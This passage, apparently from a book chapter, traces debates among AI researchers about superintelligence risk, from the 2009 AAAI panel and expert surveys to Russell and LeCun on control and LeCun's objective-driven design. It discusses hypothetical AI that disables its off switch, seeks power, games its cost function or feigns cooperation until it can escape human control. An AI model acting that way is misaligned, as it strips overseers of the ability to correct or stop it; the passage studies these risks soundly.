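Few AI researchers took part in these debates. The best record of what leading researchers thought comes from a panel that Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened in 2008. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, the members included Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Barbara Grosz, and their task was to address "the myths and potential realities" behind anxieties about AI's long-term future. After months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

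*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report by the panel's two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these fears suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. The scepticism extended to utopian hopes, which the report lists as a radical perspective alongside stories of robots running out of control, naming Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view. In the terms used here the panellists were doubters, although they were enthusiastic about what ordinary AI would do for medicine, transport, education and science.

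The report gives conclusions but few reasons. It contains no probabilities or dates, and it does not identify a flaw in Good's argument or mention orthogonality. Its closest thing to evidence is a comparison with the molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. They had faced a sudden breakthrough, whereas AI had progressed gradually, at a pace AI scientists openly called somewhat disappointing. That was a fair description of the field in 2009 and a reason to expect no intelligence explosion soon, but it gave no reason to think that a superintelligence would be safe if one did arrive.

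The panellists considered the matter still open, and some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and study how likely its different forms were. They also shared a sense that the field needed better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Their most specific worry was a nearer-term one, that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that learns about its targets over long periods and then secretly acts against them.

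## 2014 to 2019: AI researchers reply to Bostrom's warning

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined Good's intelligence explosion with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. He argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over its rivals so large that nobody could stop it. Unless people had already learned how to give it suitable goals, he thought it would probably reshape the world in ways they would not survive. Bostrom did not claim that this would happen soon, and he wrote that his argument did not depend on a coming breakthrough or on anyone's ability to predict a date. He also thought that if people solved the control problem, they could make "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment".

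Within a year Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all expressed similar fears in public, and journalists began asking people who built AI whether it would kill everyone. A blog post, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), objected that none of the three was an AI researcher and quoted people who were. Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel who now ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the popular dystopian vision was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". That is a fair reply to films in which a computer decides to rebel, but the chess robot disables its off switch in pursuit of the goal its engineers gave it.

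### Two surveys of the experts

Bostrom took his evidence about when advanced AI might arrive from surveys, including one that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that 170 replied. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys used the term more strictly, for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

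The median answers gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Müller and Bostrom then told respondents to suppose that HLMI exists, and asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Finally, respondents assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

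| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
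| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

The 31% became the best-known result, often quoted as "about one in three". It covers effects that are merely bad on balance as well as existential catastrophe, to which respondents gave 18% on average and the most-cited researchers 8%. Respondents had to assume only that HLMI exists, so the figure may include harm from human-level machines and is not quite the risk from superintelligence if it is built. The most-cited researchers leaned towards optimism, giving good effects 60% on average, but they did not dismiss the danger, since they gave bad effects 21%.

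About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and those groups were more pessimistic than the others. Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at one of the conferences, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". Müller and Bostrom worried that other doubters had stayed away too, so they pressed 28 people who had not replied to do so. Only three did, too few to show whether they were right to worry, though the two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did.

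An older poll suggests that results depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI, 41% of 123 participants answered that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% that it would take more than fifty years. In the Müller–Bostrom survey, only 4% answered that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. Some researchers may have changed their minds between the two polls, but a machine could also do most jobs without simulating every aspect of the mind, and a conference on general AI attracts people who believe in it.

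Etzioni ran his own survey in March 2016, when the AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

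Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted both the Fellows who answered "more than 25 years" and those who answered "never" as supporting his view. Together they made up 92.5% of respondents.

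### Why a distant date is not an answer

One of the 80 Fellows was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He had answered "more than 25 years", but he was worried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who responded put the chance of a bad or extremely bad effect at 15% or higher.

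The two surveys were consistent about dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI, so one would expect most of Etzioni's to place superintelligence at least that far off. Bostrom himself thought the median dates in his survey were too early, so Etzioni's reasoning would imply that Bostrom did not believe in the threat he had written a book about. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could as easily have said that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That reading goes a little too far, since a person can name a likely date for something without thinking it must happen, but it is no worse than Etzioni's.

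Etzioni had measured when superintelligence might arrive but drew a conclusion about how dangerous it would be, which is a separate question. As a rough illustration, suppose that superintelligence has a 75% chance of ever arriving (the share of Fellows who gave any date) and that the chance of existential catastrophe if it does is 8% (the figure the most-cited researchers gave for HLMI). The overall chance of catastrophe is then 6%. Moving the arrival from 2040 to 2070 doesn't change that number unless people use the extra thirty years to make the machine safer.

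A late arrival date helps only if it leaves enough time to prepare, so the length of the preparation matters as much as the date. If superintelligence is forty years away and making it safe takes ten years of research, people can wait thirty years before starting. If the research takes forty years, they need to start now. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) made this case more than a year before Etzioni's survey. The paper predicted a later arrival for HLMI than most AI scientists did, but argued that research should begin anyway, because a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change. Nobody knew whether that estimate was right, but a survey about arrival dates could not refute it.

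Dafoe and Russell also warned against trusting experts who say something will never happen. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, called extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake is a good reason not to treat the question as settled by the quarter of Fellows who answered "never", though one case does not show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible.

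Etzioni also objected that gloomy predictions overlook AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity is useful. In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the step from "not soon" to "not a threat". His complaint was fair against newspapers that reported superintelligence as imminent, but Bostrom had never said it was.

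### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the doubters their most quoted line in February 2015. He told the news site Fusion that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars" (the interview is now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*). He said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively.

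Ng also goes from "not soon" to "no need to worry", but his argument is better than Etzioni's. He thought that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had by then read nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people. If the dangerous machine will work on principles that nobody has discovered, safety research done today may not apply to it. This argument has some merit. Some of the early worry about AI goals assumed that programmers would have to write "human welfare" in code, but engineers ended up training systems on human writing instead.

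But at least one problem can be studied in advance, because a planner has a reason to stop its owners from switching it off whatever algorithm it runs on. Ng was also less sure about timing than his comparison implies. In a Quora answer that HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he wrote that everyone in his field hoped for a technological breakthrough and that "none of us can predict when there will be one". If he couldn't predict the breakthrough, he couldn't be confident that it was centuries away.

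Critics also attacked the comparison itself. A commenter in the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI) observed that Ng had picked a problem that would plainly be absurd to work on. Nobody was trying to fill Mars with people, but Baidu and its competitors were spending heavily to make AI more capable. Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

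Ng also spoke up because he thought fear of "evil killer AI" led policymakers to spend effort on a phantom and neglect the jobs that automation would destroy. This argument about priorities depends on the risk being as remote as he said. Other practitioners were more worried even then. Demis Hassabis, for example, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company, DeepMind, to Google.

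### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created Keras, a popular software library for deep learning, disputed a different step of the argument in his essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (27 November 2017). He expected civilisation to build superhuman AI eventually, over a long period, but denied that such an AI would then rapidly build a much better one. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

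Chollet first claimed that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He argued that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human, so it makes no sense to imagine a mind that is more intelligent regardless of its situation.

Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including chaotic ones in which the past is no guide to the future. In the world we live in, some methods are more general than others. Suppose that someone wants to predict the tosses of a coin that may be biased. A rule due to Laplace puts the probability of heads, after M heads and N tails, at

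(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails the rule gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 2/3. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, a program that always predicts 73% does better at first, but Laplace's rule nearly catches up within a couple of hundred tosses. The rule also works for a coin with any other bias, where the fixed program fails. A person is more general still, because a person would notice if heads and tails alternated, while Laplace's rule would go on predicting roughly 50%. There is no obvious reason why something could not be more general than a person, so the theorem fails as an objection. However, the comparison does not show how much harder it is to build something more general than a person than to build something more general than Laplace's rule.

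Chollet next argued that a brain needs the right body and upbringing. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and noted that children who grow up without human company do not acquire language. He concluded that improving a machine's "brain" would not be enough to make it more intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not prepared human brains for octopus bodies or for childhoods without people because neither occurred often enough to matter, but an engineer could design for both. He granted that any mind needs some experience to learn a task, but denied that it must therefore need a lot.

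Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself Go in three days that year, without studying any human games, and had become far better than any person. Human players depend on a culture of Go built up over centuries, and the program had managed without it. The example is weaker than Yudkowsky suggested, because a program can play itself at Go as fast as its computers allow and see immediately who has won, whereas a medical trial takes as long as the patients take to recover. Yudkowsky admitted that one might argue against generalizing from Go to other reasoning, but he had not yet seen anyone do it.

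Chollet then argued that if intelligence brought power in proportion, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that had defeated everyone else and gain extraordinary control over their surroundings, and mostly they don't. Yudkowsky thought this was like concluding that no human could walk on the Moon because the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket. All humans have brains of nearly the same size and design. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than other people's and did not run ten thousand times faster, so we can learn little from the differences between people about a machine that differs from us by that much. Chollet's observation does show that being somewhat cleverer than one's rivals is not enough to take over the world, but he gave no reason to think that the same holds for very large differences in intelligence.

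Chollet's most important argument in the essay was that building an AI takes a whole civilisation, with billions of people working over thousands of years and drawing on books, mathematics and computers. He argued that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in this process, and that a single AI could no more build its successor than a single person could build an AI. Yudkowsky replied that one machine can outdo the accumulated effort of many people, as Deep Blue had shown at chess. He also cited a game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. He took this as evidence that adding more human brains helps little when they can communicate only by talking and typing.

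Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to share the computers of the day. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of fifty, which means 95% of the possible gain would be lost to waiting for experiments. He was conceding part of Chollet's point, and Chollet was right that there are bottlenecks outside the brain. The two men disagreed about whether the remaining speedup would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

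Finally, Chollet argued that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode, because they run into bottlenecks and resistance. His examples included factory robots that build better factory robots and empires that use their conquests to conquer more. He considered science the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, and said it progresses at a roughly constant rate even though the resources that go into it grow exponentially.

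A formula from Bostrom's book helps to show what is at stake here. Bostrom took the rate at which a system's intelligence improves to be the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of making further improvements. Once an AI does its own research, the effort grows with its intelligence I, so for some constant c,

dI/dt = cI / difficulty.

I grows exponentially if the difficulty stays the same, but if the difficulty rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and I grows by the same amount each year. Chollet described this second, linear kind of progress, so he was in effect claiming that problems get harder as fast as researchers get better.

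Yudkowsky replied that any graph of world economic output refutes the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially. That is correct, but exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. He also pointed out that a nuclear bomb is a feedback loop that runs far faster than an economy, so the existence of slow loops does not make every loop safe. He broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science, but he blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hold back a single unified machine. He gave no evidence for this in the reply. If science has slowed because the easy discoveries are gone, machines will face the same problem.

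Yudkowsky had set out to show that Chollet's arguments were invalid, not that an intelligence explosion would happen, and he mostly succeeded, because none of the arguments proves an explosion impossible. But in the title on his own website, Chollet claims only that an explosion is implausible, and his point about rising difficulty is still a reason to doubt that it would be fast. The two could not settle by argument how fast it would be, because that depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, which nobody had measured.

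### Brooks on bad predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-creator of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was more concerned with how people come to believe such forecasts. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), published in MIT Technology Review, he listed seven common errors. People overestimate a technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. They imagine future machines so powerful that no argument about their limits can succeed. When a program performs one task well, they assume it is as generally competent as a person who could do the same. They use words such as "learn" for very different processes in people and machines, they expect exponential trends to continue forever, and they underestimate how long it takes to put new technology to use. They picture what Brooks called Hollywood scenarios, in which one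 thing changes suddenly while the rest of the world stays the same.

Most of the list concerns timing. Brooks thought people were overestimating AI again, as they had in the 1960s and 1980s, but probably underestimating its long-term prospects. This puts him among those who doubt superintelligence will come soon, and the reply to Etzioni also applies to him.

Brooks's point about Hollywood scenarios would matter even if superintelligence did arrive. He argued that nobody will build a superintelligence by surprise, because many less capable machines will come first and people will learn from them and adapt. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quotes him as counting AI that "has values different from ours and might try to destroy us" among things that are not going to happen. Experience with earlier machines would help if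 they showed their faults while they were still weak. It would help much less with the agent Bostrom described, which cooperates with people until it expects to do better without them. An intelligence explosion would also leave people less time to learn, so Brooks's reassurance depends on doubting, as Chollet did, that one will happen.

### The robot that fetches coffee

On 26 September 2019 LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued against instrumental convergence, or at least something close to it, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They said people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together among our primate ancestors, since intelligence helped an animal to rise in the group and have offspring. But intelligence is only a means to whatever goals a creature has, and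 AI did not go through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct. Even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are highly intelligent, yet they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The article did not answer the claim that a machine without any such instinct might still resist being switched off. Russell put that claim to LeCun in a discussion on Facebook. He described a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has no built-in hatred, ambition or will to live. A person in the model might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person would interfere. Russell called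 this a simple mathematical observation.

The calculation is the same as for the chess robot. If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, it presses the button whenever k is less than q, where k is the value it loses by pressing and q is the chance that the person switches it off first. In Russell's model, k is zero.

Zador and LeCun objected, in effect, that k would not be zero in real life. Zador pointed out that people fight back, so a robot would be taking a risk if it attacked them to make sure it could fetch coffee. An all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone either, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Retaliation also deters only a robot that might lose, so it stops protecting people as machines become more powerful than humans.

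LeCun preferred to deliberately include more variables in the machine's objective. He thought engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without terms that forbid harm. If the first safeguards missed something, people could add new ones, as they do when they educate children or pass laws. They could also build a second machine designed only to stop the first, and he expected the specialized machine to win if the two had similar computing power. He compared Russell's worry to the fear that cars will kill people if nobody fits brakes. LeCun later developed these ideas into a proposed design for safe AI.

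Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun had mentioned that several years earlier Facebook had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks. Russell said it stopped because the objective was wrong, and that Facebook had given that objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the episode supported his own view, because Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective.

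LeCun and Russell were both right about Facebook, and the example shows where they disagreed. Facebook's ranking software could not resist when engineers changed its objective. A capable planner could, and it would have the same reason as the chess robot to protect its current goal. LeCun's plan to correct mistakes as they appear therefore works only if the machine lets people correct it. He assumed that engineers could physically modify its objective, but Russell doubted that they could rely on this. Russell preferred a machine that is uncertain about what people want and so avoids disturbing things whose value it doesn't know.

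The *Scientific American* article did not answer Russell's argument. It refuted the idea that intelligence brings a lust for power, which was common in films but played no part in his argument. LeCun's comments on Facebook did answer Russell, by denying that anyone would build the machine he describes. Russell's model proves that a robot whose only objective is coffee would be dangerous, but it does not show how hard it is to write a better objective. Russell thought nobody could work out the right one in advance, while LeCun thought writing one would be much easier than governing people, whose basic drives we cannot edit.

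Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even the remaining risk to everyone's lives. Bengio thought it was reasonable to hope for a solution but saw no guarantee of one. He also worried that a careless or greedy person might release a dangerous AI even if safe designs existed. Four years later, he signed the statement on extinction.

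LeCun was doubtful as well as optimistic. He said that no existing system was autonomous in the sense that mattered, and that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for one, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with that quote. His doubt and his optimism are somewhat at odds, because it is hard to be confident that an autonomous machine's objective will be easy to edit if nobody knows what the machine will look like.

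### Chollet, Brooks and Ng in 2025 and 2026

Chollet has moved from criticising ideas about general intelligence to trying to build it. His website describes him as a co-founder of the AI company Ndea and of the ARC Prize, a competition built around his puzzles for testing AI. The first interest listed there is algorithms "capable of autonomous abstraction (i.e. general intelligence)". The 2017 essay is still on the site, with a summary that attributes belief in an intelligence explosion to a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of self-improving systems. One can try to build a general learner without expecting it to improve itself at an explosive rate.

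Chollet's doubts about present methods have had to become more precise. While still at Google, he argued on the Mindscape podcast episode *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* that large language models would never be truly intelligent, though other approaches might be. In 2025, as quoted on Willison's weblog, he took passing ARC-AGI-1, his first set of puzzles, as a sign that a system has at least some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He added that people did not appreciate how simple the test was.

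Brooks still doubts that AI will advance quickly. In January 2025, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, he denied that AI was about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. Those forecasts are about employment, and a program can do much of the coding before a company stops hiring coders. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews the dated forecasts he made eight years earlier about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He found that they had held up well and that, if anything, he had been slightly too optimistic. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, but did not foresee that it would be language models. A good record on how fast cars and rockets come into use is weaker evidence about software, which can reach millions of users without a factory. Up to 2036, he expects robot hands to remain "pathetic"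 beside human ones and language models to need a lot of machinery around them to keep them boxed in.

Ng still doesn't think AI could wipe out humanity, and he says talk of extinction makes the companies behind it look more powerful, according to boldstart's *Andrew Ng warns AI hype is distorting its true value*. In his New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he complained that AGI had become a hype term and proposed a new version of the Turing test to check claims that somebody has built it.

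Ng's timeline seems to have changed. In 2015 he spoke of hundreds or thousands of years before AI might turn evil. In February 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reported that he put AGI decades away, using a demanding definition of AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. These forecasts are about different things, and he may still think danger is much further off than AGI. But the World Economic Forum article estimated that making such machines safe would also take decades, and on that estimate the safety work could not wait.

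## From 2022: reasons for expecting superintelligence to stay under human control

On 30 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Center for AI Safety published its statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Critics could no longer object, as they could in 2015, that the people raising the alarm did not build AI. Leaders from Meta had not signed.

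The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, and does not mention superintelligence, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the warning even though he was sure machines would one day surpass people. In 2019 he had complained that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine. In June 2022 he published such a design in the paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and he soon cited it as a reason not to worry.

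### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 LeCun took part in a public debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

LeCun told The Hub, a Canadian news site that interviewed all four speakers beforehand, that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He said nobody could explain how to make a superhuman machine safe because nobody had invented one, just as nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe. He thought engineers would have to build such a machine deliberately, starting with systems much less intelligent than people, which they could run in a closed environment and switch off. If they couldn't make it safe, he said, they would stop, as they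 had with nuclear-powered cars and with Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket.

Project Orion is an awkward precedent because it ended after a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. Governments helped to stop it, and the people warning about AI want them to do the same again. LeCun also said that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines. Tegmark answered that companies that keep a human chief executive will lose to companies that install an AI, and that the same is true of armies and governments. Each could then feel forced to hand over control even if all would prefer that nobody did.

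Mitchell argued that AI systems have no agency or desires and that people project these onto anything that uses language. She had looked into a widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines, and lied to the worker. She found that a person had typed every prompt and suggested the hiring service, and that the model could not use the web. This discredits the story, but companies have since given their models web access and let them work alone for long periods.

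Karl von Wendt, who thinks the risk is serious, summarised the four speakers' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). His summary shows that the two opponents of the motion had little in common.

| | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes, though important elements are missing | No |
| Could AI escape human control? | No, because people won't build unsafe AI | No, because AI will stay below human level for a long time |
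| Could malicious people use AI to end humanity? | No, because the good side will have better AI | No, because AI adds little to existing threats |
| What is wrong with taking the risk seriously? | It slows innovation and delays the benefits | It draws attention away from harms AI does now |

In the debate, LeCun put the risk at about that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark took to be about one in 100 million. LeCun has no doubt that superhuman machines will come, so his estimate of the risk if they are built has to be about as low as his estimate of the overall risk. He would need to be almost completely sure that people can control them. Yet he told The Hub that his solution was one "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works."

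Bengio corrected von Wendt, who had listed 10–50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. That range was the probability of superhuman AI, and Bengio had taken it from a show of hands at a workshop.

Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards, and opposition rose from 33% to 36%, a small win for LeCun and Mitchell. The voting system had failed at the end, so people voted later by email, and von Wendt did not know how many had replied. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but many more could have switched in both directions and produced the same net shift of three points. The vote also did not show whether listeners agreed with Mitchell that superintelligence is not coming or with LeCun that it will obey.

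### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun calls his design objective-driven AI. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, describes how such a machine chooses what to do:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, s₀.
2. A planner, which LeCun calls the actor, proposes a sequence of actions a₀, a₁ and so on.
3. A world model predicts the state that would follow each action, so that sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). The machine learns this model largely by watching the world, for instance on video.
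4. A task cost T measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail costs G penalise danger in every predicted state along the way.
5. The planner revises the actions until the total cost is as low as it can make it, and then the machine acts.

For a plan with n steps, the total is

T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ).

Engineers already use this method, called model predictive control, with world models they write by hand. LeCun wants the machine to learn the model and plan at several levels. For a trip from his New York office to Paris, the top level's objective would be to reduce the distance to Paris, and it would give the level below it the task of reaching the airport. A lower level would plan how to get down to the street and hail a taxi. Guardrails would apply at every level.

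A language model produces its answer one fragment of text at a time, and its good behaviour comes from training, which may not cover the next request. LeCun, who also thinks such models will never reach human-level intelligence, wants machines to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The machine he proposes would act only after checking the predicted results against its guardrails. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a similar reason for enforcing hard limits while a system runs: training can discourage violations but cannot rule them out.

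Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine through either of two corridors. The busy one takes 5 minutes, with a 1% chance of knocking somebody over, and the empty one takes 9. The robot scores each corridor by its minutes plus the expected guardrail penalty, and takes the one with the lower score. If the penalty for a collision is w, the busy corridor scores 5 + 0.01w and the empty one scores 9, so the robot takes the empty one only if w is above 400. If its world model wrongly puts the chance of a collision at 0.1%, w has to be above 4,000. Engineers could avoid this weighing by forbidding any plan whose predicted risk is above some limit, but the robot would still depend on the prediction. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, adds that even accurate prediction does not make a system safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or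 the way it evaluates a plan.

A guardrail also solves Russell's problem of the coffee robot, at least in theory. If the penalty for pressing the button that disables the owner is greater than the value of one coffee, the robot will never press it, because it can lose at most one coffee by leaving the button alone. But the engineers have to know about the button. A more capable machine might lock the door or persuade the owner to go home, and the guardrail would have to cover those actions too.

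### Nobody knows what cost to write

LeCun's 2022 paper uses the term "intrinsic cost" for the fixed part of the cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) explains that engineers hard-wire it, as a counterpart to pain, pleasure and hunger, and that a trainable module called the critic learns to predict its future values. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that LeCun's plan could work only if somebody worked out what to put in the intrinsic cost module, and that nobody has.

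LeCun's paper suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as parts of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes points out that each gives the machine a reason to gain power over its surroundings. A robot built to avoid a low battery has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to charge it. Engineers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks the machine may need curiosity to learn at all. A useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, would also give the machine a reason to gain power.

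The paper also suggests drives for kindness, such as a lower cost when the machine perceives joy in people nearby. It gives no code, so Byrnes tried to work out how engineers might build such a drive. They could ask people to rate each frame of video from the robot's cameras from 1 to 10, based on whether people nearby are happy, in pain or praising the robot. They would then train a neural network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. A robot could earn nearly perfect scores from this network by strapping people to beds and keeping them on a heroin drip, because they would thank it for the drug.

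Byrnes says there is no good reason to be confident that the robot wouldn't do this. The network learned from ordinary scenes and may give wildly wrong scores to scenes unlike any it has seen. A planner that searches for the lowest cost will tend to find those errors. A better planner finds more of them, so the flaw becomes more dangerous as the machine improves.

LeCun concedes part of this. In his 2024 lecture, he lists learning the cost module and preventing bad plans where the world model is unreliable among the problems still to solve. He still thinks people will get the objectives right by trial and error in closed test systems. In 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, and LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea. According to Crest Africa, he named "submission to humans" and "empathy" as essential guardrails, along with simpler ones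 such as "don't run people over". Engineers can already write something close to the last rule, because a program can detect a collision, but they don't know how to write the first two, which would matter most in a superintelligence.

Trial and error is also hard to combine with a fixed cost. The 2022 paper says that the intrinsic cost must not be changed by learning or from outside, so that the machine cannot drift towards bad behaviour. That would protect a bad cost function as well as a good one. Engineers could still correct their mistakes in the next machine, if the current one lets them switch it off.

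LeCun remains confident. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that AI systems may become better than people at scientific research but "we will still be their boss", as a professor directs doctoral students. People often manage others who are cleverer than they are, but the professor has the support of a university that controls the money and the degree. LeCun himself also notes that the arrangement is meant to make the student independent.

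### Belrose and Pope: AI is easy to control

LeCun told The Hub that language models are "intrinsically unsafe". Five months later, in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope based their optimism on the methods companies use to train these models. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

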